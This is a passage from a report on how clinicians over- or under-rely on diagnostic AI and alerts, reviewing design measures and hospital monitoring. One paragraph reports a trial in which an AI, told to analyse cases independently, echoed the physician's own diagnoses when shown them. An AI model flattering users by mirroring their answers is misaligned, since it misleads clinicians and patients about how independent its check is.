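This result applies to cases like those in the test. The comparison didn't include the specialists and teams who would normally handle such cases. The physicians never saw the system's answers, so the test doesn't show how many of the system's errors they would have caught. The simulation also didn't measure treatment or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital that will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent ones.

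Deferring to a system stops being misuse when good evidence from similar patients shows that it outperforms the user, and the user cannot practically recognise the system's errors. A generalist would still be misusing such a system if they accepted its diagnosis knowing that it had used another patient's test result. The Microsoft study alone can't justify routine deference on a ward, but it weakens the assumption that a physician's disagreement is a safeguard.

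Checking would still be useful, because a physician who can't improve on the diagnosis can often verify the information behind it. In the 266 reports to the FDA, faulty data and users' errors in operating the device contributed to 26 events, about as many as errors in the algorithm (25). The physician may also know something that isn't in the record, such as how the patient looked that morning or which treatments the patient would refuse. Some errors are so dangerous and so easy to spot that a check is worthwhile even if it almost never finds one. For example, rereading a dose takes seconds and can catch a potentially fatal tenfold overdose.

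A hospital can also use physicians' independent judgement to check whether the system is still better than they are. If every physician defers to the system, no one will know how often physicians alone would have been right, and the hospital could move from a gain of 70 to a loss of 30 without noticing. To monitor this, the hospital would need physicians to record their own answers before seeing the system's in at least a sample of cases, which would also give them practice working without it.

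## Which design measures reduce misuse?

Researchers have tested several design measures against misuse. One is to ask physicians to record their own answers before they see the system's, which may change how well they use its advice. A measure that reduces over-reliance can increase under-reliance, so a fair test has to count both.

### Explanations

Explanations are meant to let a user see how a system reached its answer, notice bad reasoning, and reject the result. This works only if the explanation looks worse when the answer is wrong, and if the user can tell.

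Explanations of AI predictions did little to protect clinicians from biased models in an experiment published in 2023 and led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan, even though those explanations revealed the bias. Clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which a patient suddenly can't breathe well enough, with help from AI models, some of them deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased predictions lowered accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them.

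Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of explaining an AI's diagnoses in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether moles in photographs were melanomas or harmless. Some made their first judgment alone, and others made it with the AI's advice. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about two of them. Some people saw only its diagnosis and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how much the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

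| What accompanied the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the last two figures as percentages, but they are percentage points, not relative changes. With ten right diagnoses and two wrong ones, the average change is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, or about 7.7 points, which matches the overall gain that Xu and colleagues report for written explanations.

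Written explanations made lay people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with showing only the diagnosis, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. At those rates, written explanations improve overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so the explanations increased over-reliance but probably also improved overall accuracy, although the formats did not differ significantly on that measure.

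The 153 primary care physicians in the study had a harder task because they had to name the disease in each photograph themselves instead of choosing between two answers. Without help, their first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and advice raised that by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy in any format, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience.

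That may be too generous. A physician who is right about one time in nine has very few correct answers that the AI could change to wrong ones. Xu and colleagues also classed participants as deferential if they answered incorrectly in every case where the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would still get two such cases wrong 78% of the time (0.885²). The comparison with 320 medical students is more persuasive, because they did the same task and followed the AI more than the physicians did. But that difference also partly reflects how much each group knew.

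Written explanations improved the physicians' accuracy least, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for a bare diagnosis, though the difference could be due to chance. The explanations did seem to help physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. This may matter more than a small gain in accuracy, because a physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a dermatologist.

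The form of a written explanation also affects diagnostic accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. A control group worked alone. The others saw a GPT-4 diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points above the control group and 7.2 points above those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

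The results from Spitzer and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain answer. Some of the gain came from the model being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%). In cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

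The list of five diagnoses had a clearer effect, which was harmful. When the model's leading diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, 80% of radiologists' answers matched that diagnosis. A list can make doctors stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't on it, even though it might be expected to make them consider alternatives. Sivaraman and colleagues also found no protective effect from showing several options in their sepsis experiment.

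Heat maps have the weakest support as a way to reduce misuse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

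### Withholding doubtful predictions

If clinicians can't reliably recognise wrong advice, a system could abstain, which means withholding a prediction that is likely to be wrong and telling the user so. Developers usually estimate the benefit of abstention from past records, assuming that a clinician who gets no prediction will decide as if the system didn't exist.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The written cases again concerned acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes. Pneumonia is treated with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three, so each case required three decisions.

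Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave each possible cause a score from 0 to 100. It showed all its scores to 125 clinicians. For the other 134, it withheld only the scores likely to mislead and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The results below cover only the decisions for which the system would withhold its score.

| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Scores withheld |
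|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstention removed almost all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Clinicians who saw no pneumonia score apparently tended to think the patient didn't have pneumonia. Abstention was meant to prevent errors caused by bad advice, but it caused errors of omission. These may be more dangerous here than unneeded treatments, since a patient with untreated pneumonia can deteriorate quickly.

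The overall recovery in accuracy is uncertain. The 55% was not significantly below the unaided 62%, but Jabbour and colleagues do not report testing whether it was above 50%. The increase in missed treatments compared with no AI was statistically significant, but clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so fatigue could have contributed to the later errors.

The clinicians should have known what the message meant, because before they could continue they had to tick a statement that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition and that they should make their own assessment. But this may have been hard to remember several cases later. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other causes. If heart failure has a high score and pneumonia has none, heart failure comes to mind first.

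That suggests withholding all three scores whenever one of them is doubtful. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people saw either the AI's whole prediction or nothing. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong ones. But withholding all three scores would also remove two that might have been right. A clearer message, such as "pneumonia not assessed", might avoid that loss, but it would need its own test.

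The experiment also gave abstention an advantage it could not have in a hospital, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction, along with some right ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. A real system has to estimate which predictions are wrong. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and withholds the 150 with the lowest confidence. If 60 of those are wrong, clinicians still see 40 wrong predictions and lose 90 right ones. They may also trust those 40 more, because they expect the system to withhold uncertain predictions.

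### Deciding before seeing the advice

A forcing step makes the user think or commit to an answer before seeing or accepting advice. The software might hide its recommendation until the doctor enters a diagnosis, or require the doctor to confirm or revise that diagnosis after seeing the recommendation. The doctor then has an answer to compare with the advice and can't mistake the system's suggestion for their own.

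Xu and colleagues compared the two orders. Half of their participants answered first and then saw the AI's advice. The rest answered with the advice in view, then reconsidered after it disappeared. Once everyone had seen the same information, the order made no significant difference to accuracy among lay people or physicians. Participants who saw the advice first were more likely to be classed as deferential, especially physicians who had written explanations (an increase of 19 points). The increase among lay people was not statistically significant, and the measure also counts people who would have been wrong anyway.

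Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports a proposal to make users give a diagnosis first and then have the AI highlight other possible conditions. Asking for the user's diagnosis first is reasonable. Highlighting other conditions resembles showing the list of possible diagnoses that made radiologists follow wrong advice, although those radiologists had not committed to an answer beforehand.

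In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with a customised version of GPT-4. They ran the trial in the winter of 2024–25 with 70 American physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases, the same ones Goh and colleagues had used. One group pasted each case into the system and saw its analysis before answering. The other group answered using ordinary references, gave the system both the case and their answers, and then had to keep or revise those answers. The system was also meant to produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's, with a short critique of each.

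Physicians who saw the AI's advice before answering scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the advice and 82% after. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

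The trial doesn't show that seeing advice first is safe. Nobody planted errors, and the AI was better than the physicians on average, so deferring to it would usually have helped. Those conditions should favor showing advice first. In the AI-second group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the advice and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues had reminded participants that the system could make mistakes. Also, no group reviewed its answers without AI, so some of the 52 improvements may have come from thinking again.

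Having the physician answer first caused a different problem, because the physician's answers influenced the AI even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. The physician then learns little from the AI's agreement, as with the chatbots that Geduk and colleagues tested.

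Developers can keep the physician's answer from influencing the model by withholding it until the model has produced its own. Instructing the model to ignore the answer is not enough. The interface should still record the physician's answer before showing the model's, so that the model can't influence the physician either.

People who commit to an answer before seeing a tool's advice also tend to stick to it. The dermatologists in Küper's experiment kept most of their right answers after wrong advice but corrected few wrong ones after right advice. Requiring an initial answer is therefore better suited to a tool that is often wrong than to one that is far more accurate than its users. Everett and colleagues also found that cases took an average of 92 seconds longer when the physician went first, after they excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions. That delay might be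 acceptable for a difficult diagnosis but not for every routine prescription.

### Combining independent judgments

If doctors are poor at deciding when to take advice, a hospital could take that decision away from them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a simple rule for doing this. A doctor and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second doctor, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

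For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote of two doctors and the AI, but it needs the second doctor only when the first two judgments differ. The earlier example of a doctor who is right 80% of the time and a tool that is right 90% of the time shows why it can work. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on the right answer in 72 cases out of 100 and disagree in 26. A second doctor who is also right 80% of the time would settle about 21 of the 26 correctly:

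accuracy = 0.72 + (0.26 × 0.80) ≈ 0.93

This works better than the tool alone. The second doctor doesn't need to be good at judging the tool, because they only have to decide whether the patient has the disease.

In practice, however, doctors and the AI often get the same cases wrong, so Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. Four were medical, covering skin cancer and growths found during colonoscopy, and the others included fake reviews and predictions of rearrest. For each case, the researchers calculated what the rule would have produced from people's answers without AI, then compared that with the answers people gave with advice.

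The rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than advice overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), and it did at least slightly better in every dataset. The reason is clearest in cases where a person and the AI disagreed:

| Per 100 cases | Person with AI advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is right (21 cases): AI's answer adopted | 34% | 71% |
| Only the person is right (13 cases): person's answer kept | 80% | 47% |
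| Net change in right answers | +4.5 | +8.0 |

The last row uses the earlier formula to calculate each approach's net gain over the first person's unaided answers. The second person had no opinion to defend, whereas people who received advice mostly stuck to their own. Sticking to their opinion protected them from wrong advice, but they lost more by not following correct advice.

The rule was about 10 points better when the AI was right and about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong, so it is better overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The AIs in these datasets were right 77% of the time on average. A hospital that fears one type of error, such as a missed cancer, would still need to check the rule on that error.

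The rule also needs more staff. A second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas the people receiving advice worked alone. Berger and colleagues did not compare the rule with giving those people a second opinion as well. Nobody worked under the rule during the study, and a doctor who knows that a colleague will settle any disagreement might take less care over the first answer. The rule works better for questions with a few fixed answers, such as whether to take a biopsy, than for choosing doses or planning long treatments. The second doctor also has to be competent. In the three comparisons where advice with explanations beat the rule, the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, and people without AI were right only 51% of the time.

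### Showing how reliable the advice is

A less expensive measure is to show users how far to trust the system by displaying its overall accuracy, its confidence in the current case, or its past accuracy on similar cases.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends that clinical tools show the AI's accuracy on similar past cases. It reports that, in a study of 272 participants, this information improved decisions and was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, whereas stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions. The participants were not clinicians. The study appears to be the one that *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes, in which American adults recruited online predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year.

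Each participant made 40 predictions from details such as age, education and hours worked. One group had no AI, and the other four saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

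Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and similar-case accuracy did no better than ordinary confidence scores. The experiment had little chance of showing a difference between the two measures, because Behzad and colleagues had chosen cases in which both were high or both were low.

The results also contradict the claim about confident errors. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases, and in four of those the reliability figure was misleadingly high. In those four cases, showing similar-case accuracy multiplied the odds that people would follow the wrong prediction by 1.9 compared with showing the prediction alone, and showing confidence scores multiplied them by 2.8. The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant. When the figure was suitably low, both displays cut the odds by about 40% or more.

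A reliability display therefore shifts errors from cases where the system gives a wrong answer a low reliability figure to cases where it doesn't. Whether that helps depends on how often wrong answers come with a low figure, which the developer has to measure. The language models that rated nearly every skin diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5 would rarely flag a wrong answer, however the screen presented their ratings.

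The clinical evidence is limited. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 professionals involved in breast cancer care judge ultrasound images with an AI that was about 81% accurate. When the system gave a low probability for its diagnosis, participants trusted it less and took longer to decide. The slower decisions are what a designer would want. Participants were about 1.5 percentage points less accurate when the system showed a probability of 90% or more than when it showed none. The effect and the study were both small, and everyone saw the displays in the same order, so tiredness or practice could explain the difference.

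Similar-case accuracy may still have a use in medicine, because a hospital can calculate it for local patients. A doctor learns more from "right in 41 of 60 patients over 80 on this ward" than from a national average. But the figure is less certain for smaller groups. With 41 right out of 60, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 55% to 79%. For a rare disease, the hospital may have no similar cases.

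### Fewer alerts, better defaults and required reasons

These measures mainly address under-reliance. Hospitals remove irrelevant alerts in the hope that clinicians will read the rest. Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder, which gives a rough idea of the possible gain.

Cutting the number of alerts helps only if the hospital removes those of little value. Suppose clinicians accept 14% of reminders when they get two per visit and 20% when they get one. If one of the two is useless, removing it raises the number of useful reminders accepted from 14 to 20 per 100 visits. If both are useful, removing one lowers that number from 28 to 20. The real gain from removing useless alerts could also be smaller, because Ancker and colleagues only observed clinicians and didn't change their alerts.

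Removing alerts doesn't ensure that clinicians judge the remaining ones well. The Harvard-linked practices had already screened out many unimportant drug warnings, but nearly a third of the overrides the researchers reviewed there were inappropriate.

Ranking alerts by danger lets a hospital interrupt doctors only for serious risks. In the hospital with three levels of alert, reminders stopped only 1% of the prescriptions that triggered them. Reminders with so little effect could reasonably be removed or moved to a less intrusive place on the screen. Hospitals should reserve mandatory stops for drug combinations that are almost never justified, because a doctor with a good reason to prescribe will look for a way around the stop.

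A default is the option that the software has already selected when the screen opens. It can replace an alert: for a patient with poor kidney function, the software can open the order at a reduced dose instead of warning that a dose is too high. This works even if the doctor is too busy to read anything, but a busy doctor may also accept a default that is wrong. If the default is right for 95 of 100 patients and doctors always accept it without looking, five patients get the wrong dose and no alert appears. The default reduces errors only if doctors choosing for themselves would have got more than five of the 100 doses wrong. Where the right choice varies a lot between patients, a blank field may be safer.

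Requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert should make them hesitate before dismissing a serious warning. But the junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed chose whichever reason let them continue, and requiring one for every alert adds work without making doctors think more carefully. A hospital could require reasons only for the most dangerous alerts and link each answer to an action. For instance, a doctor who chose "will monitor" would see a pre-filled order for the relevant blood test. The record would then show whether anyone arranged the monitoring, and doctors who intended to monitor would have one less step to do.

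### Training

Training can teach clinicians what a tool checks, where it fails and what its output means. It should help most with misunderstandings, such as mistaking a score for a probability. It is less clear whether training helps people recognise a plausible error in a particular case. The Pakistani physicians whose accuracy fell when they were shown planted errors had all taken a 20-hour course.

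In the abstention experiment, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points when the system withheld its score among the 181 clinicians who had not used decision-support tools in practice, but by only two points among the 78 who had. Experience may have taught the second group not to treat a withheld score as evidence about the diagnosis. But they were also older and more likely to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

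Gurney and colleagues argue that people learn when to rely on a system by using it, not by having it explained. They base this on the finding that participants made better decisions without reporting a better understanding. The income study can't establish this because it had no comparison group without practice. All participants made ten practice predictions and learned after every case whether they had been right. People who did well in practice also did well afterward, but this may only mean that some were better at the task.

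Practice with feedback is still a sensible form of training if it includes the tool's typical errors. Clinicians who never saw the tool make a mistake in practice would learn to trust it, but too many planted errors could teach them to reject sound advice. A hospital could use its own past cases in roughly their real proportions, then add extra examples of known failures and disclose that it has done so. But practice can't prepare clinicians for errors that follow no pattern, and its lessons go out of date when the software changes.

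General medical knowledge may protect clinicians from following wrong advice more than training in AI does. The physicians in the skin study relied on the AI less than the students did, and participants classed as deferential had been less accurate before they saw any advice. The staff who could gain most from a tool are also the most likely to follow its mistakes, so hospitals may help them more by giving them access to a colleague than by offering another course.

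### Matching the measure to the misuse

| Measure | Misuse it addresses | Evidence | New error it may cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | Accepting or rejecting advice without understanding it | Xu and colleagues: physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better, but lay people followed more wrong advice | A fluent explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing |
| List of possible diagnoses | Fixing on one diagnosis too early | Spitzer and colleagues: radiologists' answers matched wrong leading diagnoses more often | Overlooking a diagnosis that isn't listed |
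| Abstention | Following wrong predictions | Jabbour and colleagues: unneeded treatments returned to the unaided level, but missed treatments stayed high | Taking a withheld prediction to mean no disease |
| Answering before seeing advice | Over-reliance | Xu and colleagues and Everett and colleagues: no significant difference in overall accuracy between the two orders | Sticking to a wrong first answer; the AI may echo it |
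| Independent judgments with a tiebreaker | Poor choices about when to take advice | Berger and colleagues: 4.45 points more accurate than advice, in a reanalysis | More errors when the AI is wrong |
| Overall accuracy figure | Too much or too little trust in general | Behzad and colleagues: no significant gain, among lay people | Applying an average to an unusual patient |
| Case-level confidence or similar-case accuracy | Trusting every prediction equally | Behzad and colleagues: gains of about four points over no AI, among lay people | Following confident errors more often |
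| Fewer, ranked alerts | Ignoring important alerts | Ancker and colleagues: acceptance fell 30% for each extra reminder per visit | Missing a danger that no longer triggers an alert |
| Defaults | Wrong routine choices and ignored warnings | Reasoning from the workflow, not a measured effect | Accepting the default for an exceptional patient |
| Required reasons | Careless overrides | Newton and colleagues: junior doctors described entering nearly meaningless reasons | False entries in the record |
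| Training | Misunderstanding the tool's purpose or output | Indirect: experienced users in the abstention experiment missed fewer treatments | Blanket suspicion, or confidence based on an old version |

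## How can a hospital detect misuse once a tool is in use?

Researchers have tested most of these design measures only in experiments, so a hospital that adopts one still has to find out how its own staff use the tool. To do that, it needs a record of what clinicians saw and did, and a way to judge whether the advice was right.

### What to log

*A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum record that links what the software displayed to what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. Two of the four authors work for a company that makes diagnostic software, and nobody has yet tested the framework in a hospital. The table adapts the proposed record to a sepsis alert and adds the clinician's first opinion.

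| What to log | Example | What the hospital can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model 3.2, alert threshold 0.6 | Whether a change in behaviour followed an update |
| Inputs | Temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results, with times | Whether the advice was wrong because the data were wrong |
| What the clinician saw, and when | Red banner opened at 14:05 | Whether the clinician ignored the alert or never saw it |
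| Clinician's view beforehand, if recorded | "Infection unlikely", 14:02 | Whether the advice changed anyone's mind |
| Action | Antibiotics ordered at 14:20 | Whether the clinician followed, adapted or rejected the advice |
| Reason | "Already treated in emergency department" | Whether a rejection had a clinical basis |
| Outcome | Blood culture result, transfer to intensive care | Whether the patient came to harm |

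A hospital needs to log whether each alert appeared on the clinician's screen and whether the clinician acknowledged it, as well as that the software produced it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died after a visit to a Kenyan clinic. The clinic's software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. But red alerts didn't always appear on the screen at that time, and the system wasn't yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody can tell whether the clinician dismissed the alerts or never saw them.

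Kirchhoff and colleagues also propose logging which patients the tool was meant to cover and whether it was running. Whether it was running can matter. In the randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, a configuration error gave some control-group clinicians access to the tool, affecting 45 consultations.

### Why the acceptance rate misleads

Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong.

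| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 720 of 800 (90%) | 800 of 800 (100%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| All recommendations accepted | 880 of 1,000 (88%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |

Both wards accept 88% of recommendations, but ward A acts on twice as many wrong recommendations as ward B and also rejects 80 sound ones. Ward A's staff barely distinguish right advice from wrong, accepting right advice only slightly more often. A campaign to raise acceptance would be harmful in ward B, which already accepts all the right advice, so any additional recommendations it accepted would be wrong. Comparing either ward with the roughly 80% override rate typical of drug-interaction alerts would not help, because that rate also combines responses to right and wrong advice.

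In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed clinicians' responses to 1,000 serious alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, followed it partly in 573, and rejected it outright in 232. A hospital that counted both full and partial adherence as acceptance would report a rate of 77%. Yet the panel judged 716 of the responses unjustified, and at least 484 of those came from clinicians who had followed the advice at least partly.

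A low rate of change can be just as misleading, because it doesn't prove that clinicians are rejecting harmful advice. In the earlier record review by Agweyu and colleagues, clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of consultations after receiving the model's advice, yet more than half of the harmful recommendations still appeared in the final notes.

### Reviewing a sample of cases

To estimate the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice separately, a hospital needs experts to judge whether the advice was right in a sample of cases. A simple random sample works, but it will contain few rejections if clinicians accept nearly everything. The hospital can instead review a fixed number of accepted recommendations and a fixed number of rejected ones, then scale each group's results up to its full size.

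If reviewers look at 100 of ward A's 880 accepted recommendations and 100 of its 120 rejected ones, they should find about 18 errors among the accepted ones and 33 among the rejected ones.

share of wrong advice accepted = (0.18 × 880) / (0.18 × 880 + 0.33 × 120) = 80%

An analyst who forgot to scale up would divide 18 by 51 and conclude that the ward accepted only 35% of the wrong advice.

The hospital will also want to review cases that look dangerous, such as large doses or unexpected deaths. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related problem, the use of AI models to grade other clinical AI. It recommends analysing high-risk samples separately and also randomly sampling unflagged cases, because targeted review finds only the kinds of problem that someone already suspects. The random sample should include cases where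 the clinician and the tool agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

Reviewers can also over-rely on a recommendation, so they should first judge each case from the patient's record, before seeing the tool's advice and without knowing what the clinician did or how the patient fared.

Even trained reviewers often disagree. In the study by Korom and colleagues, two physicians who had received training and reference examples independently rated each of 1,387 visits. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error had a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

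Disagreement on this scale can distort the results. If reviewers mislabelled one in ten recommendations in the two-ward example, ward A would appear to accept 83% of wrong advice instead of the true 80%, and ward B 58% instead of 40%. Ward B would look much worse than it is because it accepted every right recommendation, including those the reviewers mislabelled as wrong.

A third reviewer can settle disagreements about questions with a definite answer, such as whether a note includes an instruction to seek emergency care. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that reviewers can reasonably disagree on other questions, such as whether a note is complete enough. For those, the hospital should report the range of opinion instead of forcing a single answer.

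### When treatment changes the outcome

A useful prediction often leads to treatment that stops it from coming true, so a hospital can't always judge the prediction by what happens to the patient.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care alone. Its alerts lead clinicians to order antibiotics sooner. Suppose such a system flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into shock without extra treatment. If the ward treats all 100 and prevents half of the cases, 20 patients go into shock, compared with 40 on a ward that ignored every alert. If the hospital judges the system by these outcomes, the system looks half as accurate on the ward that used it well, and the hospital might count 20 successful treatments as responses to false alarms.

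The opposite error can also occur. If doctors stop treatment because the predicted chance of survival is low, the patient's death makes the prediction look right.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) considers a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Clinicians who trust it arrange more follow-up appointments for patients with high scores. Statistical methods can adjust for this by comparing patients who had similar risks but different follow-up. These methods depend on the record containing the clinicians' reasons for choosing whom to follow up. As trust grows, fewer high-risk patients go without an appointment, which leaves fewer patients for comparison. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a test for whether predictions are changing outcomes at all, and suggests repeating it because the answer may change over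 time.

A more direct solution is shadow mode, in which the software records its advice but doesn't display it. This shows what clinicians do without the tool and how their patients fare. It is easiest to justify during a gradual rollout, when some staff don't have the tool yet anyway. It still raises an ethical problem, because it withholds warnings that could help patients. In the study by Korom and colleagues, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the software had raised several red alerts that staff couldn't see.

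### Other signals in the log

A hospital can look for patterns that suggest misuse without having an expert review every case. For example, a doctor who accepts a page of advice within two seconds hasn't read it. Fast acceptance can still be sound if the doctor had already reached the same conclusion, so speed is stronger evidence of misuse when the accepted advice contained a known error, or when the doctor accepts advice almost as quickly in difficult cases as in easy ones.

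The hospital can also search for cases where clinicians accepted advice that plainly conflicts with the patient's record, such as a recommendation for a drug to which the patient has a recorded severe allergy. Each case deserves a prompt check, although the allergy record may be wrong. Finding no such cases is only slightly reassuring, because clinicians are more likely to miss errors that look plausible.

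Override reasons are more useful when the hospital compares them with what happened next, such as whether the patient had a blood test after a doctor wrote "will monitor". A sudden rise in one reason may also point to a fault in the tool. If half the doctors on a ward start writing "already on this drug", the software may have stopped reading the medication list.

Differences between users also need careful interpretation. Kirchhoff and colleagues give the example of a senior specialist who overrides most alerts and a junior doctor who accepts most of them. The alerts may be too basic for the specialist, and the junior doctor may need training or be relying on the tool too much. Higher acceptance at night could reflect tiredness or a different mix of patients.

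The hospital should also check the tool's accuracy separately for each patient group. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may remain accurate overall while getting worse in one patient group or with one generation of equipment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for tracking subgroups for the same reason. If accuracy falls in one group, staff who use the tool as before could follow many more wrong recommendations for those patients.

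With enough comparisons, some differences will appear by chance. If a hospital tests 100 clinicians at the usual 5% significance level, about five will stand out even if all 100 behave alike. An unusual figure is a reason to review that clinician's cases, but treating it as proof of misuse would be unfair.

### Test cases with planted errors

A hospital can measure over-reliance more directly by giving clinicians cases in which it knows the advice is wrong. These cases should be simulated, because an error planted in live care could reach a patient who never agreed to the risk, and a plan to intercept it would depend on someone noticing in time. Staff who knew the hospital planted errors might also reject sound advice about real patients.

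Some simulated cases can reuse mistakes the tool has made. The test should also include plenty of sound advice, or a clinician could pass by rejecting everything.

If clinicians accept 10 of 50 planted errors, the estimated acceptance rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. The hospital would then know that over-reliance is a real problem, but not whether clinicians accept one error in nine or one in three.

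Suppose clinicians accept 10 of 50 planted errors before training and 5 of 50 after it. The rate appears to have halved, but the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10%, the hospital would need about 200 planted errors before the training and 200 after it. These calculations assume that every decision is independent. If ten clinicians each see five errors, one careless person can account for half of the ten acceptances, so the true uncertainty is larger.

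The 20% won't carry over exactly to the ward, where clinicians may be less alert but also meet fewer errors. The test is better suited to comparing two versions of a display, or the same staff before and after training. It needs new cases each time, because staff remember the old ones and talk about them.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health, the clinic network in Nairobi that Korom and colleagues studied, had most of this monitoring in place. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a patient's record each time the clinician finishes a section. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to open. A red pop-up marks a serious concern. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can still reject it.

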